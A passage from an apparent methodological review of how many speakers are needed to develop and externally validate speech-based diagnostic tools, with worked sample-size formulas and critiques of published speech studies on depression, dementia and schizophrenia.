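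1. The model should overfit only slightly, with a shrinkage factor of at least 0.9.
2. It should fit new people almost as well as it fits the training data.
3. The sample should give a precise estimate of the average risk.

The first criterion usually requires the most people. An overfitted model makes predictions that are too extreme, and the shrinkage factor S is the number by which developers would have to multiply the model's weights to correct its predictions. Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk at 90%. The corrected risk would be 88% if S is 0.9, which hardly matters, but 77% if S is 0.56.

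The number of people needed is

n = p / ((S − 1) ln(1 − R²/S))

where p is the number of model parameters. In a simple logistic regression, each feature adds one parameter, and features that the developers tried and then dropped also count. R² is the Cox-Snell R², a measure of how much better the model predicts than one that gives everyone the average risk. For a yes-or-no diagnosis it cannot reach 1. Its maximum is 0.75 when half the participants are ill.

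With S = 0.9 and R² = 0.2, the logarithm is −0.2513 and the denominator is 0.0251, so each parameter requires about 40 people. A model with 20 parameters requires 796 people, and one with the 88 sound features in the standard eGeMAPS set requires 3,502. For 20 parameters and equal groups, the second and third criteria require only 468 and 385 people at their usual tolerances.

The median study in the review by Uy and colleagues had 104 participants, which is enough for two parameters. If a study of that size used 20 parameters, the expected shrinkage factor would be 0.56, the same as in the example of the patient whose risk falls from 90% to 77%.

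The result depends heavily on R², which developers have to guess before they collect data. An R² of 0.2 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.76 if half the participants are ill, but about 0.88 if 10% are. A team that expects an AUC of 0.76 in ordinary primary care patients, with 10% of them ill, should therefore enter an R² of about 0.08.

| Assumption | R² | 20 parameters | 88 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
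| AUC of 0.76, half of participants ill | 0.20 | 796 | 3,502 |
| 15% of the maximum R², 20% ill | 0.0945 | 1,803 | 7,933 |
| AUC of 0.76, 10% ill | 0.08 | 2,149 | 9,454 |

The middle row uses the assumption in *The development and validation of a prognostic model to PREDICT Relapse*, the protocol for a model of relapse in depression. Its developers found no earlier model with a published R², so they chose a cautious default. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) recommends caution because a team that overestimates its model's AUC will recruit too few people. Caution is especially important for speech researchers, since the published accuracies they would start from are often inflated.

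Sample-size rules can give very different answers for the same speech study. Saunders, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal observational cohort study*, planned to recruit 450 people and record them talking about how they look after their brain health. An older pattern-recognition rule, meant for very simple classifiers, gave a minimum of 114 people for the 88 eGeMAPS features. Riley's method for continuous outcomes gave 421 for a reduced set of 40 features, with an R² of 0.3 and a shrinkage factor of 0.8. At the usual factor of 0.9, it would give about 950. The researchers acknowledged that machine learning might need many more people, and planned to use existing recordings of over 1,000 speakers if their own sample was too small.

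Many developers skip the calculation, according to the systematic review *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*. Others get it wrong. *Integration of digital physicalomics and dual-fluid metabolomics flux ratios*, a 2026 study of kidney disease, gives the shrinkage formula and reports that 15 features require 255 patients. With the study's own inputs, the formula yields 461, so the cohort of 282 was much too small.

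Meeting the minimum sample size does not guarantee a good model either. In the simulations from *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations*, a model with ten features needed 749 people if half were ill and 898 if 20% were. At those sizes, models still differed noticeably from one simulated dataset to another. The criteria control the average amount of overfitting, so an individual team's model may overfit more than that.

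### Neural networks and other flexible models

The shrinkage formula assumes an ordinary regression whose weights all come from the clinical data, so it does not suit a pretrained network such as wav2vec 2.0. That network learned most of what its weights encode from ordinary speech, and brief further training on patients changes them only a little. Counting the weights therefore greatly overstates how freely the model can adapt to the clinical data. For the smaller version of wav2vec 2.0, which has about 95 million weights, the formula would give a meaningless requirement of nearly 4 billion speakers.

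If the developers leave the network unchanged and fit a plain logistic regression to the 768 numbers it produces for each recording, the formula does apply and gives a sample size of about 30,600 people. Developers usually avoid this by penalizing large weights or by first compressing the 768 numbers into a few. Both methods reduce overfitting, but the formula does not show by how much. Flexible models can also need more data than a parameter count suggests, because they fit interactions between features and give different results with different random seeds.

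Simulation can replace the formula for such models. Shamsutdinova and colleagues offer a program called pmsims, which works in four steps:

1. The user describes the expected data, the type of model, the performance it would reach with unlimited data and the loss of performance that would be acceptable.
2. The program adjusts its artificial data until they match that description.
3. It generates many datasets of different sizes, trains the model on each and tests it on fresh artificial data.
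4. It reports the smallest size at which at least 80% of the trained models are good enough.

The researchers call the 80% requirement "assurance". If teams chose a sample size that met the target only on average, many of them, often around half, would end up with a model below it.

Shamsutdinova and colleagues compared several methods on three medical examples. The table shows how many people logistic regression needs, according to two programs, to reach a calibration slope of at least 0.9 with 80% assurance. The calibration slope measures whether predicted risks are spread out correctly. It is 1 for an ideal model and below 1 if the predictions are too extreme.

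| Example | pmsims | samplesizedev |
|---|---|---|
| 10 predictors, 6.3% have the outcome, AUC 0.82 | 3,510 | 940 |
| 44 predictors, 11% have the outcome, AUC 0.86 | 4,198 | 5,047 |
| 17 predictors, 25% have the outcome, AUC 0.80 | 1,439 | 1,857 |

The programs differ almost fourfold on the first example but agree reasonably well on two others, so a team should treat either result as approximate. Machine-learning models such as random forests needed 5 to 10 times as many people as logistic regression on average, with estimates from 2,000 to tens of thousands. Those figures come from models trained from scratch on ordinary medical records, so they do not apply directly to a speech network already trained on thousands of hours of audio.

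A team with pilot data can also estimate how many speakers it needs by extrapolating from its own results. For example, it can train the model on 50, 100 and 200 speakers, fit a curve to the performance and estimate where the curve would reach the target. These extrapolations vary in accuracy, and they fail if leakage or a shortcut has distorted the pilot results.

### Simulations for speech research

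In *Toward Generalizable Machine Learning Models in Speech, Language, and Hearing Sciences*, Ghasemzadeh, Hillman and Mehta (2023) simulated small studies like those common in their field. They generated equal numbers of artificial patients and controls and gave each person a set of features, only a few of which differed between the groups. A program then built a logistic regression by repeatedly adding whichever feature improved accuracy most. Because the researchers had made the data, they knew which features the program should have chosen.

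For nested cross-validation, they fitted an equation for the number of patient-control pairs that gives a team an 80% chance of showing that its classifier beats guessing:

pairs = aDᵇ + c

a = 39.37 − 6.718l + 0.263m

b = −1.985 − 0.023l + 0.001m

c = −0.886 + 1.507l − 0.015m

Here m is the number of features the team computes, l is the number that carry information, and D is the difference between the groups on each informative feature, in standard deviations. Since b is close to −2, halving D roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

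Suppose a team computes 20 features, and the groups differ by 0.6 standard deviations on two of them. The equation gives 89 pairs. Finding the right features takes more people:

| Goal | Pairs | People |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of a statistically significant result | 89 | 178 |
| 80% chance of choosing both informative features | 169 | 338 |
| 95% chance of choosing both informative features | 247 | 494 |

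With 89 pairs, the program chose both informative features only half the time. A study of that size could correctly report that speech differs between the groups and still be wrong about which aspects differ.

A significant result is also a low standard for a clinical tool. Even a perfectly trained classifier in this example would be right only 66% of the time, so a study of 178 people would show only that a weak classifier does better than chance. The shrinkage criterion requires about 1,080 people in the same example because it is meant to produce risk predictions that are nearly correct.

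The choice of validation method changed these numbers considerably. To detect the same difference, a single split into training, validation and test data needed at least 200 pairs, compared with about 100 for nested cross-validation, so using the data better can spare a team from recruiting many more people. The least trustworthy method was a single split in which the team also chose its features on the test data. With 50 pairs and 20 features of pure noise, its accuracy had to exceed 76.7% to count as significant, compared with 62% for nested cross-validation.

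Ghasemzadeh and colleagues assumed in their equation that features are unrelated, but real speech features overlap heavily. The equation's average error was about 4% for two to four informative features and 24% for five or six. It does not cover neural networks.

Even without a classifier, small samples provide little information when researchers examine many features. *Automated analysis of speech as a marker of sub-clinical psychotic experiences* calculates that comparing the averages of ten features between two groups requires 468 people if the differences are medium-sized.

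### Testing: the number of people with the condition

Only people with the condition contribute to an estimate of sensitivity. For a 95% confidence interval that extends a distance w on either side of the estimate, the number of cases is

cases = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / w²

For a sensitivity of 75% and a margin of 5 percentage points, the required number of cases is 3.84 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or 289. If 10% of clinic patients have the condition, the team has to recruit about 2,890 patients.

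| Margin around a sensitivity of 75% | Cases | Recruits at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 73 | 730 |
| ±5 points | 289 | 2,890 |
| ±3 points | 801 | 8,010 |

The 2,890 recruits would include about 2,600 people without the condition, enough to estimate a specificity of 90% to within about 1.2 percentage points. Cases are harder to find. A team could recruit them faster at a specialist clinic, but patients there are often more severely ill than those the tool would assess in primary care.

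These numbers don't allow for failed recordings or for a sample that happens to include fewer cases than expected. Recruiting 2,890 people produces 289 cases on average, so the team would need to recruit about 3,110 to be 90% sure of getting at least 289.

A margin of 5 points may still be too wide if the team has to show that sensitivity exceeds a minimum. Suppose the minimum is 70% and the true sensitivity is 75%. With 289 cases, the lower end of the confidence interval would clear 70% in only about half of such studies. To have an 80% chance, the team needs

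cases = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is the minimum and p₁ the true sensitivity. The result is about 638 cases, or 6,380 recruits at 10% prevalence.

Published speech studies are usually much smaller. In *Diagnostic utility of speech-based biomarkers in mild cognitive impairment*, a 2025 meta-analysis, 25 of 54 studies had fewer than 30 participants per group. With 30 cases, a measured sensitivity of 75% has a 95% confidence interval from about 60% to 90%, a range that includes both poor and excellent sensitivity.

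Tests at a second site can be just as imprecise. *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression* (2026) tested a speech model on 39 people and reported an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.82 for a standard depression questionnaire. If the two groups were about equal in size, the confidence interval around 0.63 would run from roughly 0.45 to 0.81. The study could not establish whether the model or the questionnaire was better, and according to its discussion, their intervals overlap substantially.

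### The rule of 100 cases and 100 non-cases

Researchers who test a finished model often aim for at least 100 people with the condition and 100 without. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) traces the minimum of 100 cases to a calculation of how many a study needs to detect a set change in AUC. *External validation of clinical prediction models* (Snell, Archer and colleagues, 2021) links the minimum of 100 people in each group to the statistician Ewout Steyerberg, who thought it gave reasonable power but preferred more than 250 in each.

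Collins and colleagues tested the rule with the records of more than 2 million patients of British family doctors. They calculated how well six published models for heart disease and diabetes performed in the full data. They then drew 10,000 random samples at each of 12 sizes, from 5 cases to 1,000, and compared the results from each sample with the full result. They recommended at least 100 cases and ideally 200 or more, because the confidence intervals for the AUC became reliable only as the number of cases approached 200.

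They also give examples of what happens without such a rule. One team tested a model for deaths after chest surgery on 155 patients, of whom eight died, and reported an AUC of 0.95. Another had only one case in its data and reported an AUC of 1.00, with a confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.00.

Calibration often needs more people than the rule provides, because it concerns the whole range of predicted risks. For one of the heart disease models, even samples with 1,000 cases did not fully show how much the model overestimated high risks. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 studies, each with 100 patients, of a model that predicts whether hospital patients with COVID-19 will get worse. The model's predicted risks were exactly right in these simulations. Even so, among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the estimated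 frequency of deterioration ranged from 0 to about 30% across the studies. At a predicted risk of 90%, it ranged from about 60% to 100%.

Riley and colleagues therefore treat the rule as a starting point and calculate a separate sample size for each of four quantities:

1. the ratio of observed to expected cases
2. the calibration slope
3. the AUC
4. the net benefit, which weighs correct flags against false alarms

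The study has to meet the largest of the four sample sizes. The inputs include the prevalence, the expected AUC and the distribution of predicted risks. The team can take these from the development study or a pilot.

Suppose a well-calibrated speech tool has an AUC of 0.76, and its scores on the log-odds scale are normally distributed with equal spread in cases and non-cases. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.07 either side of the AUC, which is tolerable. The interval for the calibration slope extends about 0.34 either side, so the study could report a slope of 0.66 or 1.34 for a tool whose true slope is 1. Reducing that margin to 0.15 takes about 1,040 people if half have the condition, or about 2,400 (240 with the condition) if prevalence is 10%. Riley and colleagues regard the normal assumption as a last resort, so these figures are only a guide.

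### Why recordings do not count as people

Speech datasets often look larger than they are. A team may record each participant ten times, or cut each interview into hundreds of short clips, and then report the number of clips. Clips from one person resemble each other, so another clip from the same person adds less information than a clip from a new speaker would.

Statisticians account for this with the design effect:

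effective sample size = N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

N is the number of recordings, k is the number from each person, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same person. For sensitivity, the result is whether the tool classified a recording correctly. If ρ is 0.8, a tool that misses a patient once will usually miss her again.

If 100 people provide ten recordings each and the intraclass correlation is 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2. The 1,000 recordings then carry about as much information as 122 independent ones, and recording each person more often would add little.

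| Recordings from each of 100 people | Total recordings | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 111 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 122 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 125 |

The effective sample size cannot exceed 100/0.8, or 125, however many recordings the team makes. If all 100 people have the condition and the measured sensitivity is 75%, an analysis that treats the 1,000 recordings as independent gives a margin of error of 2.7 points, when the correct margin is about 7.7.

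Repeated recordings are still useful for averaging out measurement error and for retest studies, and they add more information when ρ is low. But a team has to calculate its confidence intervals by person, for example by repeatedly resampling speakers with all their recordings. It also has to split training data by speaker, as in *Beyond Binary* (2026), which predicts cognitive scores from speech.

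Patients at the same clinic also resemble one another, because they share equipment, staff and referral habits. If a study finds its 289 cases at 20 clinics, each clinic supplies about 14. A correlation of only 0.02 within clinics then gives a design effect of 1.27 and raises the number of cases needed to about 367, provided the extra cases come from additional clinics that also supply about 14 each.

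A team can make these corrections by hand when sizing a test set, but Shamsutdinova and colleagues note that even the newest simulation methods for sizing the data used to build a classifier do not readily handle clustered or repeated data. Until they do, it is safest to enter the number of speakers, not recordings, into the formulas.

### Subgroups

A precise overall sensitivity can hide poor performance in one group, such as speakers whose accent the speech recognizer handles badly. The precision formula applies to each group separately. A study with 289 cases would include about 29 from a group that makes up 10% of patients, so a measured sensitivity of 75% in that group would have an interval from 59% to 91%.

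To estimate sensitivity to within 5 points in that group, the team needs 289 cases from it. Finding them by recruiting everyone who came to the clinic would mean enrolling about 28,900 people. Recruiting extra members of the smaller group is far more practical and requires about 2,890 people from that group. Four language groups would require 1,156 cases and 11,560 recruits in total. Few speech projects could recruit that many people, so a team may have to accept a margin of 10 points, which requires 73 cases per group.

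Comparing groups directly requires no fewer speakers. A study needs about 329 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference when sensitivity is 75% in one group and 65% in the other. A smaller study that finds no significant difference between accents has not shown that the tool works equally well for them.

Specificity is much easier to check than sensitivity. Estimating a specificity of 90% to within 5 percentage points takes 139 people without the condition in each group, or about 155 recruits per group at 10% prevalence. Even a modest study can therefore show whether the tool wrongly flags many healthy people with a particular accent. A team that can't recruit enough cases in every group can still check specificity in each one, and report sensitivity with its wide confidence intervals.

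### Whether better features or pretrained models reduce the numbers

Developers need fewer speakers to build a classifier if they follow Berisha and Liss and use a few validated measures instead of many features. With an R² of 0.2, they need about 199 people for five parameters, compared with 3,502 for the 88 eGeMAPS features. The criterion for average risk is then stricter and requires 385 people if half are ill. Even if the five measures captured much less information and R² fell to 0.1, developers would need only about 425 people.

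The saving depends on choosing the five measures from earlier research. If the team instead picks them by screening all 88 in its own data, p is still 88. Berisha and Liss offer faster development only as a hypothesis.

Pretraining a network on ordinary speech can also reduce the data needed to build a classifier. In *Machine Learning Research Requires Smaller Sample Sizes than Previously Thought*, Hickman, Liff and colleagues dispute the common belief that software for scoring language needs thousands of training examples. Their research concerned job interviews, so it is weak evidence about diagnosis, where the signal may be fainter and the reference standard less reliable. Still, a few hundred speakers are plausibly enough to build some useful speech classifiers.

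Neither argument reduces the number of people needed for testing. The formula for the precision of a sensitivity estimate has no term for the number of features or the amount of pretraining. Estimating a sensitivity of 75% to within 5 points takes 289 cases whether the tool uses five pause measures or a network trained on a million hours of audio. A team that builds its classifier with 400 speakers may therefore need seven times as many to test it in primary care.

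Pretraining can reduce the number of cases needed for testing only by making the classifier more accurate. If the true sensitivity were 80% instead of 75%, showing that it exceeds 70% would take about 153 cases instead of 638. But if a team plans for 153 cases and the true sensitivity is 75%, the study will probably be inconclusive.

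## External testing on new populations

A test on several hundred people with a condition gives a precise estimate of a tool's sensitivity, but only for people like those tested. A tool that works in a city memory clinic may fail in a family doctor's practice, where patients have milder disease and other illnesses and speak into a different tablet. External validation measures how much accuracy a tool loses in a new setting. Few published speech tools have been externally validated, so the loss is unknown for most of them.

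### How to run an external test

1. Freeze the whole tool before the first patient arrives. This covers the version of the speech recognizer, the features, the constants that rescale them, the classifier's weights and the threshold.
2. Go to the setting named in the intended use and invite every eligible patient in order of arrival. If staff choose whom to invite, they tend to leave out people who are deaf, in a hurry or hard to diagnose.
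3. Keep people with similar-looking conditions in the study. For a tool that detects cognitive impairment, these include patients with depression, hearing loss, poor sleep or an old stroke.
4. Give everyone the reference assessment, and count failed recordings as results.
5. Report the AUC, the sensitivity and specificity at the frozen threshold, and the calibration, each with its confidence interval and for each main subgroup. Give the same figures for a cheap alternative, such as a questionnaire.

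Researchers often don't fix the threshold before external testing, and the AUC doesn't show what they miss as a result. Suppose a tool's scores have a standard deviation of 1 and average 0 in people without the condition and 1 in people with it. A threshold of 0.5 gives a sensitivity and specificity of 69%, and the AUC is 0.76. At a new hospital, a different phone raises every score by 0.5. The AUC is still 0.76 because the order of the scores is unchanged, but sensitivity rises to 84% and specificity falls to 50%. Among 900 people without the condition, false alarms rise from about 278 to 450. A researcher who picks a new threshold from the hospital's own data would get 69% for both measures again and miss the shift in scores.

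Calibration needs its own check because a tool can rank patients well and still overestimate their risk. If its predicted risks add up to 90 cases in 1,000 patients and specialists find 60, it overestimates risk by half.

Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, can also hide differences between subgroups. In the routine-care depression study by Bauer and colleagues, it was 70% for people aged 18 to 29 and 67% for those in their forties. But the younger group had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 48%, compared with 70% and 65% in the older group. The classifier therefore flagged about half of the young people who were not depressed. These figures are rough because the youngest group had only 45 recordings, but a difference that large would matter to a clinic for students.

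### What counts as new

| What is new | What can change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Software versions, referral habits, diagnostic criteria | The same clinic two years later |
| Site | Rooms, staff prompts, the mix of patients | A memory clinic in another city |
| Device | Microphone, compression, noise suppression | Telephone calls instead of a tablet |
| Language | Vocabulary, grammar, rhythm, recognition errors | Spanish instead of English |
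| Age group | Voice, pausing, hearing, other illnesses | People over 65 instead of working-age adults |
| Clinical setting | Severity and the number of similar-looking conditions | Primary care instead of a specialist clinic |

A developer doesn't have to test a tool on every population, only on those it will be used with. A tool sold only to English-speaking practices doesn't need to be tested in Spanish. But if a tool was trained on specialist patients and is sold to family doctors, it has to be tested in primary care, even if it has already succeeded in three other specialist clinics.

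Most external tests change several things at once, such as the language, the microphone and the patients. It is reassuring if accuracy holds up, but if it falls, researchers cannot tell which change caused the drop or what to fix. Tests that change one thing at a time are more informative, though researchers can rarely arrange them.

### From younger to older speakers

Among studies of speech and depression, *Cross-Demographic Portability of Deep NLP-Based Depression Models* (Rutowski, Shriberg and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a test that changes only the population. The researchers, from the California company Ellipsis Health, trained a language model on transcripts from American adults with an average age of 30, then applied it without retraining to 161 people recruited through a retirement community in Southern California. Both groups used the same kind of app, answered similar open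 questions about topics such as home life, and filled in the PHQ-8 at the end of each session.

| Test group | Size | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| General population, new speakers | 3,078 sessions | 0.828 |
| Retirement community, everyone | 687 sessions | 0.761 |
| Retirement community, aged 46 to 65 | 289 sessions | 0.782 |
| Retirement community, over 65 | 328 sessions | 0.688 |
| Retirement community, same PHQ-8 result every time | 119 people | 0.82 |
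| Retirement community, PHQ-8 result changed | 42 people | 0.61 |

Rutowski and colleagues call the overall loss modest, which is fair for a model trained on speech from almost nobody over 65. However, the average includes many people under 65. The AUC was only 0.69 for those over 65, who are the main group a retirement community would be buying the tool for.

The researchers also point out that accuracy hardly fell among people whose PHQ-8 result stayed on the same side of the cutoff throughout the study. This is of limited help to a doctor meeting a patient for the first time, who does not know whether the patient's next five results will all fall on the same side. People whose results never cross the cutoff probably also tend to score far from it, which makes them easier to classify.

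The study does not test the frozen threshold. It reports sensitivity and specificity at the threshold where the two are equal, which has to be found again for each group. It also reports no calibration results. The age comparison is imperfect because sessions averaged about 450 words in the older group and about 800 in the younger group, and a shorter transcript gives a language model less information.

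### From one language to another

Models have generalized less well across languages than across ages. Rybner and colleagues (2022), in *Vocal markers of autism*, trained promising published models on new recordings in Danish and English. They then tested each model on new participants in the same study, on the same participants doing a similar but different speaking task, and on participants in another study who spoke the other language. Results for new participants were similar to those in the literature, but performance was poor on the different task, and the models did not generalize to the new language at all. The poor performance on the different task deserves as much attention as the failure in the new language, because it occurred even though the participants and their language stayed the same.

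*Voice Patterns as Markers of Schizophrenia* (Parola et al., 2023) compared the voices of 231 patients and 238 matched controls across speakers of Danish, German, Mandarin and Japanese. Reduced pitch variation was the only difference that held across languages, and it was small. Differences in timing, such as longer pauses, appeared in only some languages. In later work with Danish, German and Chinese recordings, the same group trained classifiers in one language and tested them in another. F1 scores were 70% to 80% within a language but close to chance across languages. Training on several languages together raised them to 55% to 60%, still too low for clinical use.

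The results for Alzheimer's disease are more hopeful, but the evidence is weaker. *Automated Speech Markers of Alzheimer Dementia* (2025) trained classifiers on English speakers from the Pitt corpus and tested them on 47 patients and 47 healthy controls in Chile. All participants described the same kitchen picture. The classifiers used interpretable features of timing, such as the length of pauses and words, and of word choice, such as the share of nouns and how specific they were.

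| Features | AUC, English speakers | AUC, Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Word choice | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Both | 0.88 | 0.65 |

The combination that looked best in English lost most of its advantage over guessing. A plausible reason timing would transfer better is that a person who cannot find a word hesitates in any language, while the words that go missing depend on the language's vocabulary and grammar. In the study's example, English-speaking patients overuse pronouns and Bengali-speaking patients underuse them. A classifier that had learned the English pattern would therefore treat a Bengali-speaking patient's low pronoun use as a sign of health.

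The 0.75 for timing is probably too high, though. The researchers chose the number and depth of the decision trees in their model using results in both languages, so the Spanish data influenced the choice of the model that was then tested on it. With a support vector machine, another standard classifier, timing features scored at most 0.46 in Spanish, slightly worse than guessing. The timing result therefore needs confirming before anyone relies on it. The Chilean patients were also about six years older than their controls on average (70 and 64), a difference that was not statistically significant but could still lengthen their pauses.

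The English figures are uncertain as well. The test group was about 23 people, a fifth of the 117 English speakers, and the three English AUCs did not differ significantly. The drop from 0.88 to 0.65 may therefore partly reflect an English result that was high by chance. Timing features are the best candidates for a multilingual tool, but Parola and colleagues' findings on pauses in schizophrenia are a reason to test each language separately.

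### Why healthy volunteers make the task too easy

The clinical setting is the hardest change because it alters the groups being compared. Most speech studies compare definite cases with healthy volunteers, but in a clinic, many people with the disease have it mildly and many of the others have a different condition.

Suppose a tool's scores have a standard deviation of 1 in every group. They average 0 in healthy volunteers, 0.5 in patients with other complaints that affect speech, 0.7 in mild disease and 1.5 in established disease. The same tool then has four different AUCs:

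| | Against healthy volunteers | Against patients with other complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Established disease | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Mild disease | 0.69 | 0.56 |

A typical research study would report the AUC of 0.86. If half of the ill patients in a clinic have mild disease and half of the patients without the disease have other complaints, the clinic's AUC is the average of the four cells, or 0.72. Diagnostic researchers call this a spectrum effect. The AUC drops because the mix of patients is different, not because the tool has deteriorated or the recordings are faulty. The tool does little better than chance for the patients in the bottom right cell, who are the ones the doctor most needs help with.

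In *Automated speech- and text-based classification of neuropsychiatric conditions in a multidiagnostic setting*, Hansen and colleagues (2023) used recordings from 420 people, including 67 with major depression, 106 with schizophrenia, 46 with autism, and matched controls. Models first separated people with each diagnosis from their controls, and then had to choose between all the groups.

| Diagnosis | F1, against controls only | F1, choosing between all groups |
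|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.67–0.92 | 0.57–0.75 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.71–0.83 | 0.15–0.66 |
| Autism | 0.54–0.75 | 0.35–0.44 |

The ranges cover different types of model. Part of the fall occurs because choosing between four options is harder than choosing between two. But Hansen and colleagues think the two-way models had partly learned general signs of illness, or features that several conditions share.

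The study by Bauer and colleagues shows the effect of severity within a single diagnosis. All the participants had been treated at one of ten German clinics, so the classifier had to separate those who were still depressed from those who had recovered, some of whom still had symptoms. Its balanced accuracy of 66% was close to the 67% to 77% that others have reported for patients during or after treatment, but well below the 91% that some earlier studies reached. The comparison with treated patients is closer to what a clinic would face when monitoring for relapse. Adding speech to the depression scales raised the best balanced accuracy only from 75% to 76%.

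Bauer and colleagues used a realistic sample, but they tested by cross-validation, which is not an external test. Training on nine clinics and testing on the tenth would have come closer. They also cite work by Huang, Epps and Joachim in which one method scored 91% on laboratory recordings and 72% on field recordings. Changes in patient mix and recording conditions can therefore each greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy, and moving from the laboratory to the clinic usually changes both.

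### SpeechDx: twelve encoders, no general winner

Developers hope that large pretrained networks will make these moves easier, because their training data already includes many voices, rooms and accents. *SpeechDx* (Bhalla, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of this so far. It compares 12 audio encoders, the networks that turn sound into embeddings, on 27 tasks from 12 public datasets, covering conditions from depression to COVID-19. The researchers kept each encoder fixed and trained only a single linear layer on top of it for each task.

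| Task | Best AUC (95% interval) | People in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.65 (0.47–0.82) | 56 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.75 (0.59–0.89) | 46 |
| COVID-19, Coswara dataset | 0.79 (0.74–0.83) | 418 |
| Aphasia (language loss after brain damage) | 0.97 (0.92–1.00) | 42 |

Whisper ranked highest overall among the encoders, but one trained on emotional speech did best on emotions. Another, trained on respiratory sounds, did poorly on respiratory illness. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that no current encoder generalizes reliably across clinical speech.

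That conclusion is about encoders, and most of the results behind it come from internal tests. The depression result is also too uncertain to support any ranking, since its interval of 0.47 to 0.82 is consistent with both guessing and a useful test.

The second half of the benchmark is closer to external validation. The researchers trained the linear layer on one dataset and tested it without adjustment on another, often one covering a different condition. Some of these transfers worked well. A classifier trained to distinguish people with dementia from healthy people also distinguished people with aphasia from healthy people, with an AUC of 0.94. Classifiers trained to detect negative emotion in acted or staged speech reached about 0.75 on depression, higher than any classifier trained on the depression data itself.

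Bhalla and colleagues read this as evidence that conditions share acoustic structure. That may be true, but the result is also a warning about using such a classifier for diagnosis. If a dementia classifier flags nearly everyone with aphasia, a positive result shows only that the speech is abnormal, and the doctor still has to work out why. The benchmark puts all patients in one group and all healthy participants in another, so it doesn't test whether a classifier can tell dementia from aphasia. The researchers also note that people in these datasets are typically either completely healthy or years into their condition.

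The transfer figures also overstate how well the encoders would perform in practice. Each figure is the best of 12, picked by its score on the target dataset, which a developer could not do in advance. In about half of the pairs, the encoder that transferred best differed from the one that performed best within the target dataset. An internal comparison is therefore a poor way to choose an encoder for use elsewhere.

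### Tests that are less external than they look

A paper can describe its test as blind, independent or cross-dataset even when the test data are closely related to the training data. *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025), the largest real-world study of speech and depression, is an example. It evaluated Ellipsis Health's combined voice and language model using 2,007 telephone calls between case managers and members of a health plan belonging to Highmark Health, a US insurer and care provider. The researchers used a random 1,336 of the calls to refine the model and held back the other 671. Ellipsis Health received the PHQ scores for those 671 only after submitting its predictions.

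The AUC on the held-back calls was 0.81 for a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more. Withholding the scores protects against leakage, and ordinary calls are far more realistic than laboratory tasks. But the two sets share an insurer, a telephone system, a period and a pool of 46 case managers, so this is a large and careful internal validation. The language part of the model also received the case managers' words. If Highmark's staff respond in a characteristic way to members who sound low, the model may have learned those habits, which may differ at another company.

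The subgroup results are inconclusive. Karlin and colleagues report the same AUC (0.81), sensitivity (0.72) and specificity (0.72) for all 11 subgroups, the smallest of which had 51 people. Chance alone would typically move the AUC by about 0.06 in a group that size, so identical results are very improbable, and the overall figures were most likely copied into every column. The concordance correlation, which is 1 when predicted and actual scores agree perfectly, does vary in the same tables. It was 0.61 for the least socially vulnerable members and 0.44 for the most vulnerable.

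It was also 0.61 for members aged 65 and over, the highest of any age group. Rutowski and colleagues had found the opposite with an earlier model from the same company. The calls used to refine the later model included 336 from people aged 65 and over, so the earlier weakness may have come from a shortage of older speakers in the training data. If so, developers can fix some failures in new populations by collecting the missing data.

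#### ADReSS and ADReSSo

In several dementia studies, researchers train a model on one public benchmark and test it on another. In *Toward Generalizable Cognitive Impairment Detection with Speech-Based Multimodal Large Language Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on ADReSS, released for a 2020 competition, and tested it on ADReSSo, from the 2021 competition. Accuracy was 91.5%, and 91.7% when they swapped the datasets. They present this as strong evidence of generalization and state that the datasets come from "distinct speaker cohorts", but they give no evidence in their description of the data that the cohorts are distinct.

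ADReSS and ADReSSo are both selections from the Pitt corpus, as Sun and colleagues describe. *Automated Speech Markers of Alzheimer Dementia* likewise says that Pitt made the ADReSS challenge "and its variations" possible. ADReSS has 156 participants and ADReSSo has 237, for a total of 393, but the public Pitt corpus has only about 290 people. Unless the organizers added speakers who are missing from the public version, at least 103 of the 393 entries must be repeat speakers.

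If each selection were a random draw from those 290 people, about 26 of the 71 ADReSSo test speakers would also be in the ADReSS training data, and more than half of the 48 ADReSS test speakers would be in the ADReSSo training data. The real overlap could be higher or lower, and anyone with access to the original files could measure it by matching transcripts. Until someone does, the 91.5% cannot count as external validation. Even with no shared speakers, the two datasets would share the same picture, the same recording project and any recording artifacts that survived the cleaning.

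The choice of classifier is a second weakness. Huang and colleagues tried four classifiers. In cross-validation on the combined training data, a support vector machine did best (84.7%) and a neural network did worst (77.0%). On the ADReSSo test the order reversed, with 66.2% for the support vector machine and 91.5% for the neural network. A team that had used the cross-validation results to choose its classifier before testing would have reported 66.2%.

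*LSEAD* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by largely the same team, uses the same pair of datasets to test generalization, this time with transcripts only. On the same 119 combined test recordings, logistic regression did best, at 90.0%, and the neural network did worst, at 78.2%. The best classifier differs between the two papers, so the highest of four results is partly luck.

#### Very small or mismatched test groups

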